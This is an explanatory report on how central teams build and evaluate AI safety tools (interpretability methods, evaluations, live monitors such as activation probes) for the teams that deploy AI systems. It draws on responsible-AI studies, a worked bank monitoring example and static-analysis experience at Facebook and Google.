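# Fitting centrally built AI safety tools to the teams that deploy AI systems

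## Central teams, deploying teams and the tools that pass between them

Companies that put AI systems into products use specialised software to find out why a model gave an answer, to test it before release, and to monitor it once customers are using it. Often one group, the central team, builds or selects these safety tools, and other teams have to work with them. A deploying team puts an AI system into use, such as a chatbot or a system that sorts loan applications, and is responsible for how it runs. The central team may be part of the same company or a separate company working under contract.

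The tools that central teams pass to deploying teams often suit the product badly. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of responsible AI, the usual industry name for work on fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. More than 100 of those studies described tools, guidelines or policies that were too abstract to use in building a real system. Much of the problem comes from how knowledge is divided between the teams, and the reasons for having a central team largely explain why it knows so little about any one product.

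### Why organisations centralise, and what they lose

Scarce expertise is the plainest reason. Wang, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Responsible AI*, interviewed 23 people at one large technology company: eight specialists in responsible AI and 15 designers, researchers and engineers of user experience. Few people there had the relevant knowledge, so many of those who did worked in central teams and "dropped in" to a project for one phase of its life. (The authors worked at the same company, which got them unusually frank access to a single workplace.)

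Centralising also makes results comparable. If every product group writes its own test for content about self-harm, nobody can tell whether one product is safer than another or merely had an easier test. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual solution. Employees planning a release answer a few factual questions about it, a central system sends them the requirements for the release's level of risk, and a shared testing platform does much of the measuring.

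Another reason for a central team is independence, since a group with a launch date is a poor judge of whether to launch. At Microsoft, product teams assess their own risks, but a separate central review checks before release that they have dealt with them. Deng and colleagues point out, however, that outside evaluators are not truly independent when the company pays them and sets the terms, and a central team is even less independent because its members are company employees.

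The last reason is more specific to AI. Some of the cheapest tools need a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and only whoever runs the model can read them. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), having a second language model read every conversation can double the bill if it is as capable as the first. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, adds almost nothing because the main model has already computed them. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, and their findings informed probes that now run on the public product. A firm that rents a model and gets back only text could not have done this work.

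A central team knows less about the product than the team deploying it. Deng and colleagues describe developers of general-purpose models who cannot see the real user data that application developers hold, while the application developers know little about design decisions inside the model. Deploying teams also have different legal duties. A lender must follow fair-lending rules, finance-specific definitions of discrimination, and limits on the demographic data it may collect, and a general fairness tool accounts for none of these. The product group also sets the timetable, and people doing safety work often have to fit into schedules and budgets set by others, with time for only a shallow check.

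### The two arrangements

The central team and the deploying team can belong to the same company. Microsoft, for example, put nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features through its central pre-release review from July 2025 to June 2026. Its AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. The periods do not match exactly, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most product groups deal with the central team through forms, guidance and automated tests, and that few get hands-on attention from its specialists. The company also places "champions" inside product groups to help with everyday questions. These figures are Microsoft's own, and they do not show how often a product group changed something as a result of a review or operation.

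In the other arrangement, a supplier provides tools to a separate deployer. Microsoft also does this, by letting outside developers who build on its Foundry platform use its evaluation tools and by publishing some of those tools as free, open-source software. The deployer decides what to run and whether to look at the results. The supplier may never see a real conversation, and has to learn what it needs to know about the product through documents, contracts or support calls.

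Microsoft's internal standard now has a separate chapter for AI applications that it gets from other companies, partly because it has less context on how those companies developed them. The deploying team starts from the developer's documentation of intended uses and limitations, assesses the risks of its own use, and works with the developer on later problems "where feasible". An in-house developer would be easier to reach. The line between in-house and outside developers is not always clear, though, because suppliers of custom systems must learn a good deal about the customer's business. Such systems made up nearly 30% of the 450 or more high-impact cases that Microsoft reviewed in the same year.

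### Three kinds of tool

An interpretability tool takes in a model and an input, and sometimes the model's activations. SHAP, a common method, estimates how much each feature of the input raised or lowered a particular prediction. Other tools search the activations for patterns that correspond to a recognisable concept. The output is a chart, a ranked list or a labelled pattern. Someone still has to decide, for example, whether a loan model that relies heavily on postcodes is a problem.

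An evaluation takes in a model or a whole application, a set of test cases and a rule for scoring. In ASSERT, an open-source framework that Microsoft released in June 2026, the user writes a requirement in ordinary language, such as that an AI agent (a system that takes actions through other software) must ask for approval before it spends money. The framework breaks the requirement into specific behaviours, which people can inspect, and generates test cases for them. It then runs the cases against the system and scores each outcome against the original requirement. The result is a set of scores on made-up cases. Teams usually run such tests before release, but they can also run ASSERT repeatedly on a system already in use.

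A monitor works on live traffic. It takes in a system's inputs, outputs or activations, computes a score, and compares that score with a threshold. The probes of Kramár and colleagues look for requests for help with cyberattacks. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the user's request, the model produces a list of numbers, **x**. The simplest probe multiplies each list by a learned list of weights, **w**, and averages over all *n* tokens:

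score = (**w**·**x**₁ + **w**·**x**₂ + … + **w**·**x**ₙ) / *n*

If the score exceeds the threshold, the system can intervene instead of continuing its reply. The output is therefore a yes or a no, and whoever sets the threshold decides how to balance false alarms against missed attacks. Better probes combine the tokens in more complex ways, but they still compare a score with a threshold. Probes also show that the categories overlap, since a probe reads a model's internals like an interpretability tool and serves as a monitor.

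### What it means for a tool to fit

The idea of fit comes from research on office computing. Goodhue and Thompson (1995), in *Task-Technology Fit and Individual Performance*, argued that a technology improves a person's work only if the person uses it and it fits the task. They found what they called moderate support for this model in data from more than 600 people in two companies. The study long predates the tools discussed here, but its distinction between use and fit carries over well. A central team that counts logins is measuring use, which a company can push to 100% by requiring everyone to run a tool before launch, even if the tool helps nobody.

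A safety tool fits its users to the degree that it gives them what their task needs, when they need it, using no more resources than they can spare. Goodhue and Thompson suggested splitting fit into components so that an organisation could diagnose where its systems fail their users. No standard split has emerged since. According to TheorizeIt's *Task-technology fit*, an entry in an online catalogue of information-systems theories, researchers have modified the original measure many times to suit their own studies. For AI safety tools, most failures of fit are of five kinds.

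A tool may work correctly but not measure what the deploying team needs to know. Standard fairness libraries compare approval rates between groups, which suits classifiers, models that sort cases into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". A team with a chatbot wants to know whether the bot becomes manipulative or drops its persona over a long exchange, and Deng and colleagues found that such teams get little help from those libraries.

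A correct finding can also come too late for the team to act on it easily. The specialists whom Wang and colleagues interviewed often joined projects after the team had made decisions that were by then hard to reverse. For example, a team might learn from a test in launch week that an assistant should never have had access to customers' payment histories, a problem it could have fixed three months earlier by changing a diagram.

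Sometimes a tool needs data or access that its user lacks. A company that supplies an AI service may want to test it for bias, but the sensitive records it needs may belong to the application developer, a separate organisation. Conversely, a deployer that rents a model and receives only text cannot use a probe, because it has no access to the model's activations.

A tool's errors and delays can be acceptable in one product and unacceptable in another. When Kramár and colleagues tested their selected probe on several kinds of harmless request, it wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of short cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks. The maker of a general assistant might accept these rates, but a team running a course for security students would see the probe flag about one legitimate question in fifteen. The difference reflects how the researchers chose thresholds.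 They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic 25 times the weight of false alarms on the lookalike questions, and ten times the weight of missed attacks, because they wanted almost never to flag an ordinary request. That choice is sensible for Gemini as a whole but wrong for the security course. The harm from delay also depends on the product, since a ten-second check does no harm in an overnight batch but ruins a live chat.

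Finally, the report may go to someone who cannot act on it. At the company that Wang and colleagues studied, some formal reviewers could block a release, while user-experience staff had less power to change a project's direction. A user-experience researcher who receives an alert about a harmful feature may agree with it but be unable to stop the release. Engineers call a report that its recipient does not act on an "effective false positive", even if the report is correct.

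Making the tool more accurate is a central team's natural response to complaints, but it addresses only one of the five failures, the problems caused by the tool's errors.

### Counting errors: a bank's assistant

A hypothetical bank runs a customer-service assistant that handles 50,000 conversations a day. Its central team supplies a monitor that flags conversations in which the assistant may have done something harmful, such as misstating a fee or revealing another customer's details. The team that runs the assistant has enough staff to review 100 flagged conversations a day.

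Suppose that on one day 100 of the 50,000 conversations contain a real problem, and that the monitor produces these counts:

| | Real problem | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 | 499 | 579 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 49,401 | 49,421 |
| Total | 100 | 49,900 | 50,000 |

Recall is the share of real problems that the monitor flags (80 out of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags (499 out of 49,900, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are real problems (80 out of 579, or about 14%).

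The central team would probably advertise the first two numbers, which sound good, but the reviewers' daily work depends on the third. They can read 100 of the 579 flagged conversations. If they pick at random, they will find about 14 real problems and leave about 86 of the day's 100 real problems unseen. They should find more by starting with the highest-scoring conversations, if the scores put real problems near the top.

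Precision also depends on how common problems are in this product, which the central team may not know. If only 10 conversations a day went wrong, the same recall and false-positive rate would yield 8 real problems among roughly 508 flags, and precision would fall below 2%. The deploying team can work out precision from its own reviews, but not recall, because the 20 missed conversations are among the 49,421 that were not flagged. To estimate recall, someone has to search those conversations for missed problems or run the tool on test cases with known answers.

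To keep 80% recall within 100 reviews a day, the monitor could raise at most 20 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 0.04%. The lowest false-positive rate on ordinary short prompts among the classifiers Kramár and colleagues compared was 0.1%, which would give the bank about 50 false alarms a day. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because those classifiers look for cyberattack requests, not a bank's mistakes.

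## How to find out what a deploying team needs and whether a tool meets it

Suppose the bank's central team had set its monitor's threshold without knowing that the reviewers could read only 100 conversations a day. The team could have learned this with one phone call. Learning how often the assistant goes wrong would have been harder, because the people who run it may not know. A central team therefore needs several methods, starting with ones that take little effort and show what people find difficult, then moving on to ones that take more and show whether a tool helps.

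Researchers have mostly stayed at the cheap end. Of the 161 studies of responsible AI that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people do their own work and asks about it as they go, and only two ran controlled experiments. (Some studies used more than one method.)

### Interviews and observation

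Interviews are the quickest way to learn what a team does, who makes its decisions and what it has already tried. The interview studies in the review had 27 participants on average, which is less than a week of interviews at an hour each, though analysing the transcripts takes much longer. A central team studying one product can probably manage with five or six interviews, as long as it talks to the people who will receive the tool's reports as well as their manager.

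Interviewees tend to describe how the work is supposed to go. If someone asks a reviewer at the bank what she does with a flagged conversation, she will probably recite the procedure: read it, classify it, pass serious cases to a supervisor. If asked about the last one she closed, she may remember that she gave it ten seconds because the previous forty were false alarms. In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who build AI products and asked about specific events in their work. They asked each person to show how they had used a planning tool in a recent project and to recall an occasion when an ethical concern came up. They had an imaginary project ready for anyone who could not think of one.

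Specific questions do not help much in predicting whether people will use a tool. Almost anyone will say they would use a helpful new tool, since saying so doesn't commit them to using it. People who volunteer for an interview about AI safety are also likely to care about it more than their colleagues do, and staff may hold back criticism if the interviewer built the tool.

Surveys reach more people, about 200 on average in the reviewed studies and as many as 1,000. They are useful for finding out how common a known difficulty is, but bad at uncovering one that nobody has thought to ask about.

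Observation corrects some of what interviews get wrong. Someone who spends a morning beside the bank's reviewers might see them copy a reference number from every alert into a second system because the alert does not show the customer's account. The reviewers might never mention this in an interview because they do it so often that they no longer notice. The main difficulty is getting access. The observer will see confidential conversations, so a manager and probably a lawyer have to agree. The work also takes days. People take more care when someone is watching, and a morning's observation will probably miss a crisis that happens twice a year.

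### What the interviews have established

The complaint that tools and guidelines are too abstract, which appears in more than 100 of the reviewed papers, runs from the earliest studies, in 2019, to those of 2025, and it comes from people in many kinds of job. One survey from 2024, by Bughin, found that more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe had similar trouble putting published guidelines into practice. It would be strange to doubt it. People who cannot work out how to apply a checklist are the best witnesses to that fact. (The figure counts papers, though, so it does not reveal what share of teams have the problem.)

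The review's evidence that more teams now use such tools is weaker. In studies from before 2022, many participants had never heard of the open-source toolkits for testing fairness or explaining models, and often first saw one when the researchers showed it to them. Since 2023, researchers have met many people who already use these toolkits and adapt them to their own work. Use has probably grown, but the earlier and later studies involved different people. Companies also created more specialist jobs in responsible AI over the same years, so later researchers may have found more specialists to interview. Vaast avoided this problem on a related question by returning in 2023 to 26 practitioners interviewed in 2020, who described a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Few studies have followed the same people over time to track their use of tools.

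The reviewed studies have large gaps in who took part. Only nine of the 161 included anyone from Asia, and the review gives inconsistent figures for the share with American participants (about 80% in one place and about 38% in another). The studies also rarely include lawyers, compliance officers or procurement staff, who may strongly influence which tools a team gets. Most of the research concerned older predictive systems, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how far the findings apply to generative AI. They also call for studies inside frontier laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pace and the stakes may produce different problems.

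This is much stronger evidence of complaints than of remedies. A hospital developer who says that a fairness tool is too general is reporting an experience, but if the same developer says that a healthcare version would solve the problem, that is a prediction about a tool that may not exist yet, and it could easily be wrong. More than 120 of the papers report that companies give this work too little priority, and a team with no time for a general tool may not have time for a tailored one either. Testing the prediction requires building the tailored version and comparing it with the general one. Only 19 of the 161 studies proposed new tools or processes for a particular application, field or stage of development. The review left out papers that tested a tool without studying practitioners, so it misses some technical evidence about remedies, but that evidence would not show whether a tool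 changes what a team does. Deng and colleagues want researchers to move from listing problems to testing solutions in the field.

### Co-design

In co-design, the future users of a tool help shape it while it is still easy to change. Researchers learn which parts of a design people misunderstand or dislike, and the users often suggest ideas the designers had not thought of. Co-design takes more preparation than an interview because the researchers have to bring something for people to react to.

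Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024; a different Wang from the one who led the interview study described earlier), in *Farsight*, held one-hour sessions with ten Google employees who wrote prompts for AI applications. The researchers wanted to build a tool that would help such people think of the harm an application might do. Each participant brought one of their recent prompts, tried early versions of the tool on it while thinking aloud, and then rated all the design ideas, including some that existed only as sketches. Three of the four participants with expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms while writing prompts, but none of the other six did.

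At the participants' request, the researchers added categories of harm, a way to rate the severity of each harm, and more control over the language model's suggestions. They dropped a cartoon-style assistant modelled on Microsoft's Clippy, which participants disliked. Participants gave their lowest rating to a feed of the latest news about AI failures, so the tool opens instead on news stories that resemble the user's own application. One software engineer admitted to using compliance tools such as checklists only when there was no choice. Partly for that reason, the researchers put Farsight inside the program where people already write prompts and had it show a small warning symbol that users can click for details. They did not adopt one participant's suggestion of a game-like system of rewards for thinking of harms, or another's that the tool rewrite risky prompts automatically.

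Wu and colleagues gave their eight practitioners a smaller part in the design, showing them five drafts the researchers had already made and asking which would work in practice. The study addressed a different problem, the handover of a developer's technical plan to a product manager or designer, which five of the eight said often broke down. All eight preferred a plan divided into stages, such as collecting data and training the model, to a plain written description. They were more divided on three ways of looking for harms. For example, four liked a detailed questionnaire for its depth, but the amount of reading put two off.

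The resulting tool, AI LEGO, combines the parts people liked. A developer fills in a block for each stage of the plan, guided by a question. A colleague without technical training then goes through the blocks with a checklist, and can ask a language model to play someone the system would affect, such as a recruiter with too many applications to read.

Participants in co-design improve the tool in front of them but seldom ask whether their organisation wants it. A designer who later tested AI LEGO said they had not even thought about who in the organisation would want such a tool, because it came across as a way of looking for faults. A central team could have learned this earlier by including someone who would have to approve the tool or pay for it.

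### Pilots and logs

In a pilot, usually one or two teams use the tool in their real work for a few weeks, while software logs what they do with it. The log can show how many reports people opened, how long they kept them open and what they did next. At the bank, it would show within days that reviewers were leaving more than 400 alerts unread each evening.

Logs are harder to interpret than they look. If a reviewer marks 400 alerts as "resolved" at five o'clock, the resolution rate may look excellent when she was only clearing her screen. If an alert stays open for twenty minutes, she may have been studying it closely or she may have been at lunch. Asking her what happened with a few specific entries can settle this. It takes an hour and is probably the most useful hour of the pilot.

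Pilots take more work than interviews because engineers have to connect the tool to a live product. A pilot's logs may also contain customers' data, and they record how individual employees work, so the central team should decide who can see them before the pilot starts. It should also be careful about generalising from a successful pilot. The first team to volunteer usually has someone who likes the idea, and it gets more help from the tool's makers than they could give to fifty teams. People also pay more attention to a tool when it is new.

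### Controlled comparisons

A pilot cannot show what would have happened without the tool. To find that out, the evaluator needs a comparison group. Farsight and AI LEGO, for example, both went on to use one.

Wang and colleagues tested Farsight on 42 Google employees. Each person first spent up to ten minutes listing, without help, the harms that an email summariser might cause. They then examined a program that detects toxic text, using one of three aids: the full version of Farsight, a "Lite" version with fewer features, or a document that combined Microsoft's advice on foreseeing harms with a published list of harm types. Fourteen people used each aid. Finally, everyone listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

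On average, people who had used the full version listed 2.42 more harms the second time, those who had used Lite listed 3.00 more, and those who had used the document listed 0.14 fewer. The improvement seems real, at least over an hour or so. Lite's result is surprising because it lacked the tree diagram and the ability to add and edit use cases, which were among the features that participants in the design sessions had rated most highly. With only 14 people in each group, the difference between Lite and the full version may be due to chance. Still, there was no sign in the test that those popular features made people better at thinking of harms on their own, so the ratings from the design sessions were a poor guide to what would help on this measure.

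The researchers also measured how likely and how severe the harms people listed were. They found no change in either, but this is weak evidence because the raters disagreed so much. Seven experts scored the harms without knowing which aid each person had used. On the usual scale, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they reached 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. With so little agreement, their average scores could hide a real improvement or decline.

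Wu and colleagues tested AI LEGO with 18 practitioners in six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer. The developers wrote plans for imaginary systems, such as one that screens job applications, and the other two reviewed the plans separately. Everyone used three tools in varying order. Reviewers found an average of 1.9 problems per plan with an ordinary shared document and Microsoft's advice, 3.7 with a simpler version of AI LEGO, and 5.6 with the full version, which added the imaginary stakeholders. Two of the researchers, who did not know which tool had been used to find each problem, judged those found with AI LEGO more likely to occur but no more severe. They agreed much more than the Farsight raters did, with agreement scores of 0.64 for likelihood and 0.51 for severity before they discussed their differences.

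However, the team members had never met, and each took part in a separate video call. This is an odd way to test a collaboration tool, although it let the researchers control what each person saw. Nobody had to persuade a developer to change a plan, which may be the hardest part in a real company. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend trying the tool in working teams.

Both experiments measured the length and quality of a list. A longer list is useful if it contains a serious problem that the team would otherwise have missed, but someone has to sort through it, just as the bank's reviewers have to sort through their alerts. Because the applications were exercises and the sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes, neither experiment could show whether a tool would prevent any harm. Even so, they took a lot of work. The Farsight study required 56 hours of sessions, and then three raters scored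 each of the 989 harms.

### Usability and effectiveness

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examines how researchers and companies evaluate these tools. It distinguishes usability, or how easily people can use a tool, from effectiveness, or whether using it in a particular setting causes the intended result. A documentation template that engineers can fill in without help is usable, but it is effective only if filling it in leads to fewer people misusing the data.

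A review of 37 publications about 27 tools found that only four directly discussed claims of effectiveness. Most of the others focused on usability, often through workshops, interviews or think-aloud sessions. The tools were chosen for variety and collected in late 2022, so the proportions may not hold for all tools or for newer ones. The lack of evidence on effectiveness is still hard to dismiss, and Deng and colleagues' 161 studies similarly included only two controlled experiments.

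The evaluators often recruited participants from their own contacts, and in several of these evaluations every participant worked for the evaluators' employer. Participants usually worked alone on a public dataset. Under these conditions, someone might easily find an unfair pattern in a decades-old census file but later be unable to persuade a manager to delay a launch because of a similar pattern in the company's own data. Berman and colleagues distinguish whether a tool can work from whether it makes a difference when people use it.

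They also criticise the many evaluators who ask whether a tool suits the way people already work, and count it as a success if busy engineers can use it without reading the instructions. Often a team needs the tool because its usual way of working lets problems through. The bank's reviewers might welcome a monitor that flagged only 20 obvious cases a day, because they could easily check them in an afternoon, but it would miss at least 80 of the day's 100 problems. A tool has to fit the task, and sometimes the team has to change its habits to use it.

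Michael Madaio co-wrote both the scoping study and *Farsight*, which appeared at the same conference in 2024. Farsight's evaluators also recruited from a single company and had people work alone, although they evidently knew the drawbacks. This suggests that evaluators take these shortcuts because they lack time and access. A central team inside a company has an advantage here because it already knows the deploying teams and can usually obtain the records.

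### A measurement plan

Suppose the banking group has 12 product teams that use the old monitor. The central team has written a new version, which gives a reason for each flag and hides flags with low scores, and wants to know whether the new version is better.

The central team should record a baseline by taking the same measures for a couple of months while everyone still uses the old version. Before starting the baseline, it should also write down what counts as acting on a report. Correcting a fee, contacting a customer or changing the assistant's instructions would count, but closing the alert would not. If the team waits until the results are in, it will be tempted to choose the definition that makes the new version look best.

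Next comes a staggered rollout. The central team draws lots, and four product teams get the new version at once, four more after two months and the last four after another two. Drawing lots matters because otherwise the keenest teams would go first. A simple before-and-after comparison can be convincing when the change is very large, as when engineers at Facebook began to fix far more of the bugs found by a program called Infer once its reports appeared during code review. Smaller changes may have other causes, such as a quiet month or a new manager. The teams still waiting for the new version show how much would have changed anyway, and the central team can subtract that amount:

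effect = (early teams after − early teams before) − (waiting teams after − waiting teams before)

Economists and health researchers call this a difference-in-differences estimate. Berman and colleagues list it among the methods that people evaluating responsible AI tools could borrow from other fields. With invented figures, the results after two months might look like this:

| Average per team | Early, before | Early, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after | Effect |
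|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reports that led to action | 12% | 30% | 12% | 17% | +13 points |
| Staff hours per week | 50 | 38 | 50 | 47 | −9 hours |
| Known problems missed | 20% | 33% | 20% | 21% | +12 points |

The first row is the action rate, the share of a tool's reports that lead someone to act. It has risen, and the work takes less time, so the early teams will probably say they like the new version. But the monitor now misses a third of the problems, because some of the hidden low-scoring flags pointed to real ones. If the central team had measured only the first two rows, it would have called the new version a success. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on which problems the monitor misses, since a few misquoted fees matter less than one customer's details sent to another.

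The third row is the hardest to fill in. Someone reading the bank's unflagged conversations at random would find a real problem in about one of every 2,500. Test conversations with known faults take less work, but people write only the faults they can imagine. The central team should also trace customers' complaints back to the original conversations to see which ones the monitor didn't flag, and have someone read a sample of conversations that scored just below the threshold.

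Staff hours should cover all the time the deploying team spends on the tool, including time engineers spend installing it and arguing about false alarms, because a monitor can easily save a reviewer one hour and take up two hours of an engineer's time.

Several things can spoil the comparison. If the developers change the new version during the two months, nobody will know which version produced the result, so they should make only urgent repairs. Product teams that share reviewers should switch on the same date, because what the reviewers learn from the new version will affect how they use the old one. The calculation also assumes that the early and waiting teams would have changed by the same amount without the new version, which is more believable if their figures moved together during the baseline. Finally, 12 teams is a small number. The central team may have tens of thousands of flags,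 but flags from the same team depend on the same people and product, so it should calculate the uncertainty from differences between teams.

A company with only one AI product cannot stagger a rollout across teams, but it can randomly assign each conversation to the old or new version of the tool and compare what happens to the flags from each. The same reviewers will handle both, so their habits may carry over, and the comparison will probably understate any effect that depends on how much they trust the tool.

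## Where in the team's work the tool should report

How often teams act on a tool's reports depends on when the reports arrive as well as how accurate they are. The best measurements of this come from static analysis tools, which look for faults in a program's code without running it. Facebook and Google have run these tools on the work of thousands of engineers and counted how often a report led to a repair. Although these are not AI safety tools, the division of labour is similar, with a central team building the tool and engineers on other teams deciding whether to act on its findings.

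### Infer at Facebook

Infer looks for faults that can crash an app, such as an attempt to use a value that doesn't exist. At first, Facebook's static-analysis team ran it once a night on all the code in the company's Android app. The team read the results and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the developers who seemed best able to solve them. The developers fixed almost none of them, even though the team had worked hard on accuracy and believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms.

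The team then set Infer to run whenever an engineer submitted a change for code review, in which a colleague reads the change before it joins the company's main code. Infer posted its findings as comments on the change. The share of reported problems that developers fixed rose above 70%, although the analysis and its false-positive rate stayed the same.

This surprised the static-analysis team but not the developers, who gave two explanations. One was the effort of switching attention. A developer who gets a report about last year's login screen while working on photo uploads has to put the uploads aside and remember how the login screen works. During code review, the developer is already thinking about the code and expects comments on it. The other explanation was relevance. It can be hard to tell who should deal with an old fault, since the person who wrote the code may have changed teams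 or left the company. A comment on a new change goes to its author.

A comment that arrives after the review loses both advantages, so the team aimed for results within 15 to 20 minutes. Because analysing a whole app could take more than an hour, Infer concentrated on the changed code and by default reported only problems the change had introduced.

This before-and-after comparison was not randomised, and the two sets of reports differed in more than their timing. The nightly lists covered code already in use, while the review comments covered new code. A survey of Google developers, reported in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018), suggests that this difference matters. It asked about the same kinds of fault found at two stages. Developers considered 74% of the faults real problems when a check stopped new code from compiling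 (being translated into a form that a computer can run), and 21% when they received a proposed repair to existing code. Testing and code review had probably already caught most of the harmful faults in the existing code.

Some of Infer's improvement may therefore have come from reporting faults that were more worth fixing. A central team that reported a backlog of old findings during code review should not expect a 70% fix rate.

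### FindBugs at Google

Starting in 2006, Google made three failed attempts to get its engineers to use FindBugs, a static analysis tool. In the first, FindBugs ran every night over all of Google's Java code and put the results on a dashboard. It found hundreds of faults, but few engineers looked at the dashboard because it was outside their usual workflow. Those who did had trouble telling new faults from old ones.

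Next, a small central team sorted the new findings by hand and filed bug reports on the most important ones. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers took part in a company-wide week devoted to FindBugs warnings. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings and filed 1,746 bug reports, but engineers fixed only 640 of the problems, 16% of those reviewed. The effort of switching attention doesn't explain the low fix rate well, because the week was set aside for dealing with the warnings. According to Sadowski and colleagues, many of the faults were real but not important enough to fix.

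In the third attempt, Google had FindBugs post comments during code review. The same arrangement later worked for Infer, but it failed at Google. Some comments arrived late, and some described old faults as new. Developers could hide warnings or filter them by confidence, so two people looking at the same change might see different results. Too many reports were not worth acting on, and developers lost trust in the tool. Google dropped the arrangement in 2011, when it replaced its code-review software. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues reported in *Tricorder* that by 2014 only 35 developers were running FindBugs themselves, and 20 of them did so just once that year.

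### Error Prone and Tricorder

Google's later tools did much better. Their makers counted effective false positives, including correct reports that nobody acted on. One check, for example, looked for misuse of a text-formatting function that accepts only the placeholder "%s". About once a week, someone complained that the check had miscounted the placeholders, but each time the check was right and the person had used a different placeholder. The complaints stopped after the central team changed the message to say that the function accepted only "%s".

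Google sets different limits on effective false positives at different points in an engineer's work. Error Prone adds checks to the Java compiler, and a failed check stops the build until the engineer deals with it. These checks must produce no effective false positives and add less than 5% to build time. Before turning on a check, the central team finds every existing case of the problem in the company's code and sends each project's owners a repair to approve, so that the new check doesn't halt work on projects that had been running without trouble. Google also avoids compiler warnings that let the build continue, because engineers ignored them.

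Tricorder posts comments in code review, and fewer than 10% of each check's comments must be effective false positives. Sadowski first chose this limit "somewhat arbitrarily", but other companies use a similar one. Results normally have to arrive within five to ten minutes. Many comments include a suggested fix that the developer can apply with a click. In early 2018, developers did this about 3,000 times a day.

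Each comment also has a "Not useful" button, which lets the reader file a complaint with the people who maintain the check. Reviewers can click "Please fix" to ask the author to deal with the problem. The central team uses the clicks to calculate a rate for each check:

not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks / ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks)

A check whose rate reaches 10% goes on probation, and its author has to show progress. Above 25%, the central team may turn the check off. In 2014 a faulty update sharply raised one check's rate, and the check's author used the complaints and click records to find the cause.

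The formula doesn't count people who read a comment and ignore it, because they click nothing, yet ignored comments are the most common kind of effective false positive. Google later reported that Tricorder's overall rate of effective false positives was just below 5%. If that figure also comes from clicks, the real rate is probably higher.

Engineers elsewhere in the company, not the central team, wrote 125 of the 146 analysers in Tricorder in January 2018. Many of them had just struggled with a fault and wanted to stop it happening again. With FindBugs, only a few people had known how to add a check. Teams using Tricorder could also turn on optional analysers for a whole project. People outside the central team could contribute to AI evaluations too. The people who handle complaints at the bank know which fees its assistant gets wrong, and they could write test questions that the central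 team would not think of.

### Four places for an AI tool to report

An AI safety tool can report while someone is changing a prompt or model, when the team is deciding on a release, while customers are using the product, or in a periodic audit. The table's figures for reports made during a change come from Google's code tools. The other figures are rough estimates that depend on who has to respond and how badly a mistake would affect them.

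| Reporting point | Who responds | Tolerable delay | Tolerable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| During a change | The person making it | 1 second while typing; 5 to 10 minutes once there is a draft to review | Under 10% of reports lead to no action; none if the check stops work |
| Release review | Someone who can hold the release | A few hours, or overnight | About 1 sound release in 20 held by mistake |
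| Live use | The software itself, or a reviewer on duty | About 1 second to stop a reply; minutes or hours for a reviewer | Far less than 1% of harmless conversations interrupted; for reviewers, as many false alarms as they have time to read |
| Periodic audit | Specialists | Days or weeks | Most reports can be false alarms if the harm is serious |

Google's 10% is measured against all reports, while the 1% for live use is measured against harmless conversations. About 86% of the bank monitor's flags were false alarms, so it would fall far short of Google's standard for review comments.

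In *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, Harrison, Bryson and colleagues (2024) tested whether warnings work better during a change. They paid 51 data scientists to build a model that would approve or refuse loans without human oversight. In the data, which the researchers had invented, 60% of white applicants and 13% of Black applicants were approved. A program called Retrograde could warn the data scientists about problems such as using race or gender to make the decision. The researchers randomly chose 17 people to see warnings throughout the work, 17 to see them only near the end and 17 to see none.

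Twelve of the people who saw no warnings used race or gender in their final model, as did 11 of those who saw late warnings and five of those who saw warnings throughout. The people who saw late warnings still had time to change their models, but one said they had not taken the warnings fully into account because "they only popped up at the end". Both groups that saw warnings also saw a separate one, about unequal performance between racial groups, at about the same point in the work. Their models had similar racial gaps in performance, which were smaller than those in models built without warnings. This fits the idea that timing caused the difference in the use of race and gender.

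The evidence is still limited. Harrison and colleagues did not compare the groups statistically because the groups were so small. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, a gap at least as wide as 11 against five would turn up in about one experiment in 12 even if timing had no effect.

Warnings can also come too early. Some of the code tools that Google abandoned had shown warnings in the editor while engineers were still trying things out. An evaluation that ran on every half-written prompt would probably be just as annoying, so it makes sense to wait until someone saves a draft or asks a colleague to review it.

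At release review, the person responding has more time and can stop the release. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes an automated release check for a marketing assistant that a company was developing for its own use. Each time engineers merged a change into the main code, a program ran a set of test scenarios, which grew from 59 to 133 during the study. It measured how often the assistant completed its task, kept track of earlier messages, passed safety tests and cited sources where needed, and how quickly it replied. A version that met all five targets could go ahead. The program rejected any version that fell far short of one target, for example by scoring below 66.5% on safety when the target was 95%. Engineers reviewed the cases in between.

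Over four weeks and 38 runs, the program rejected two versions. Both had serious problems with citing sources and would have passed without that measure. The safety tests caused neither rejection, so the study cannot show whether they would catch a dangerous version. Maiorano also based the targets on the assistant's earlier results. The assistant had been citing sources in 88% to 95% of the cases that needed them, so a target of 80% would catch a collapse but could miss a slow decline.

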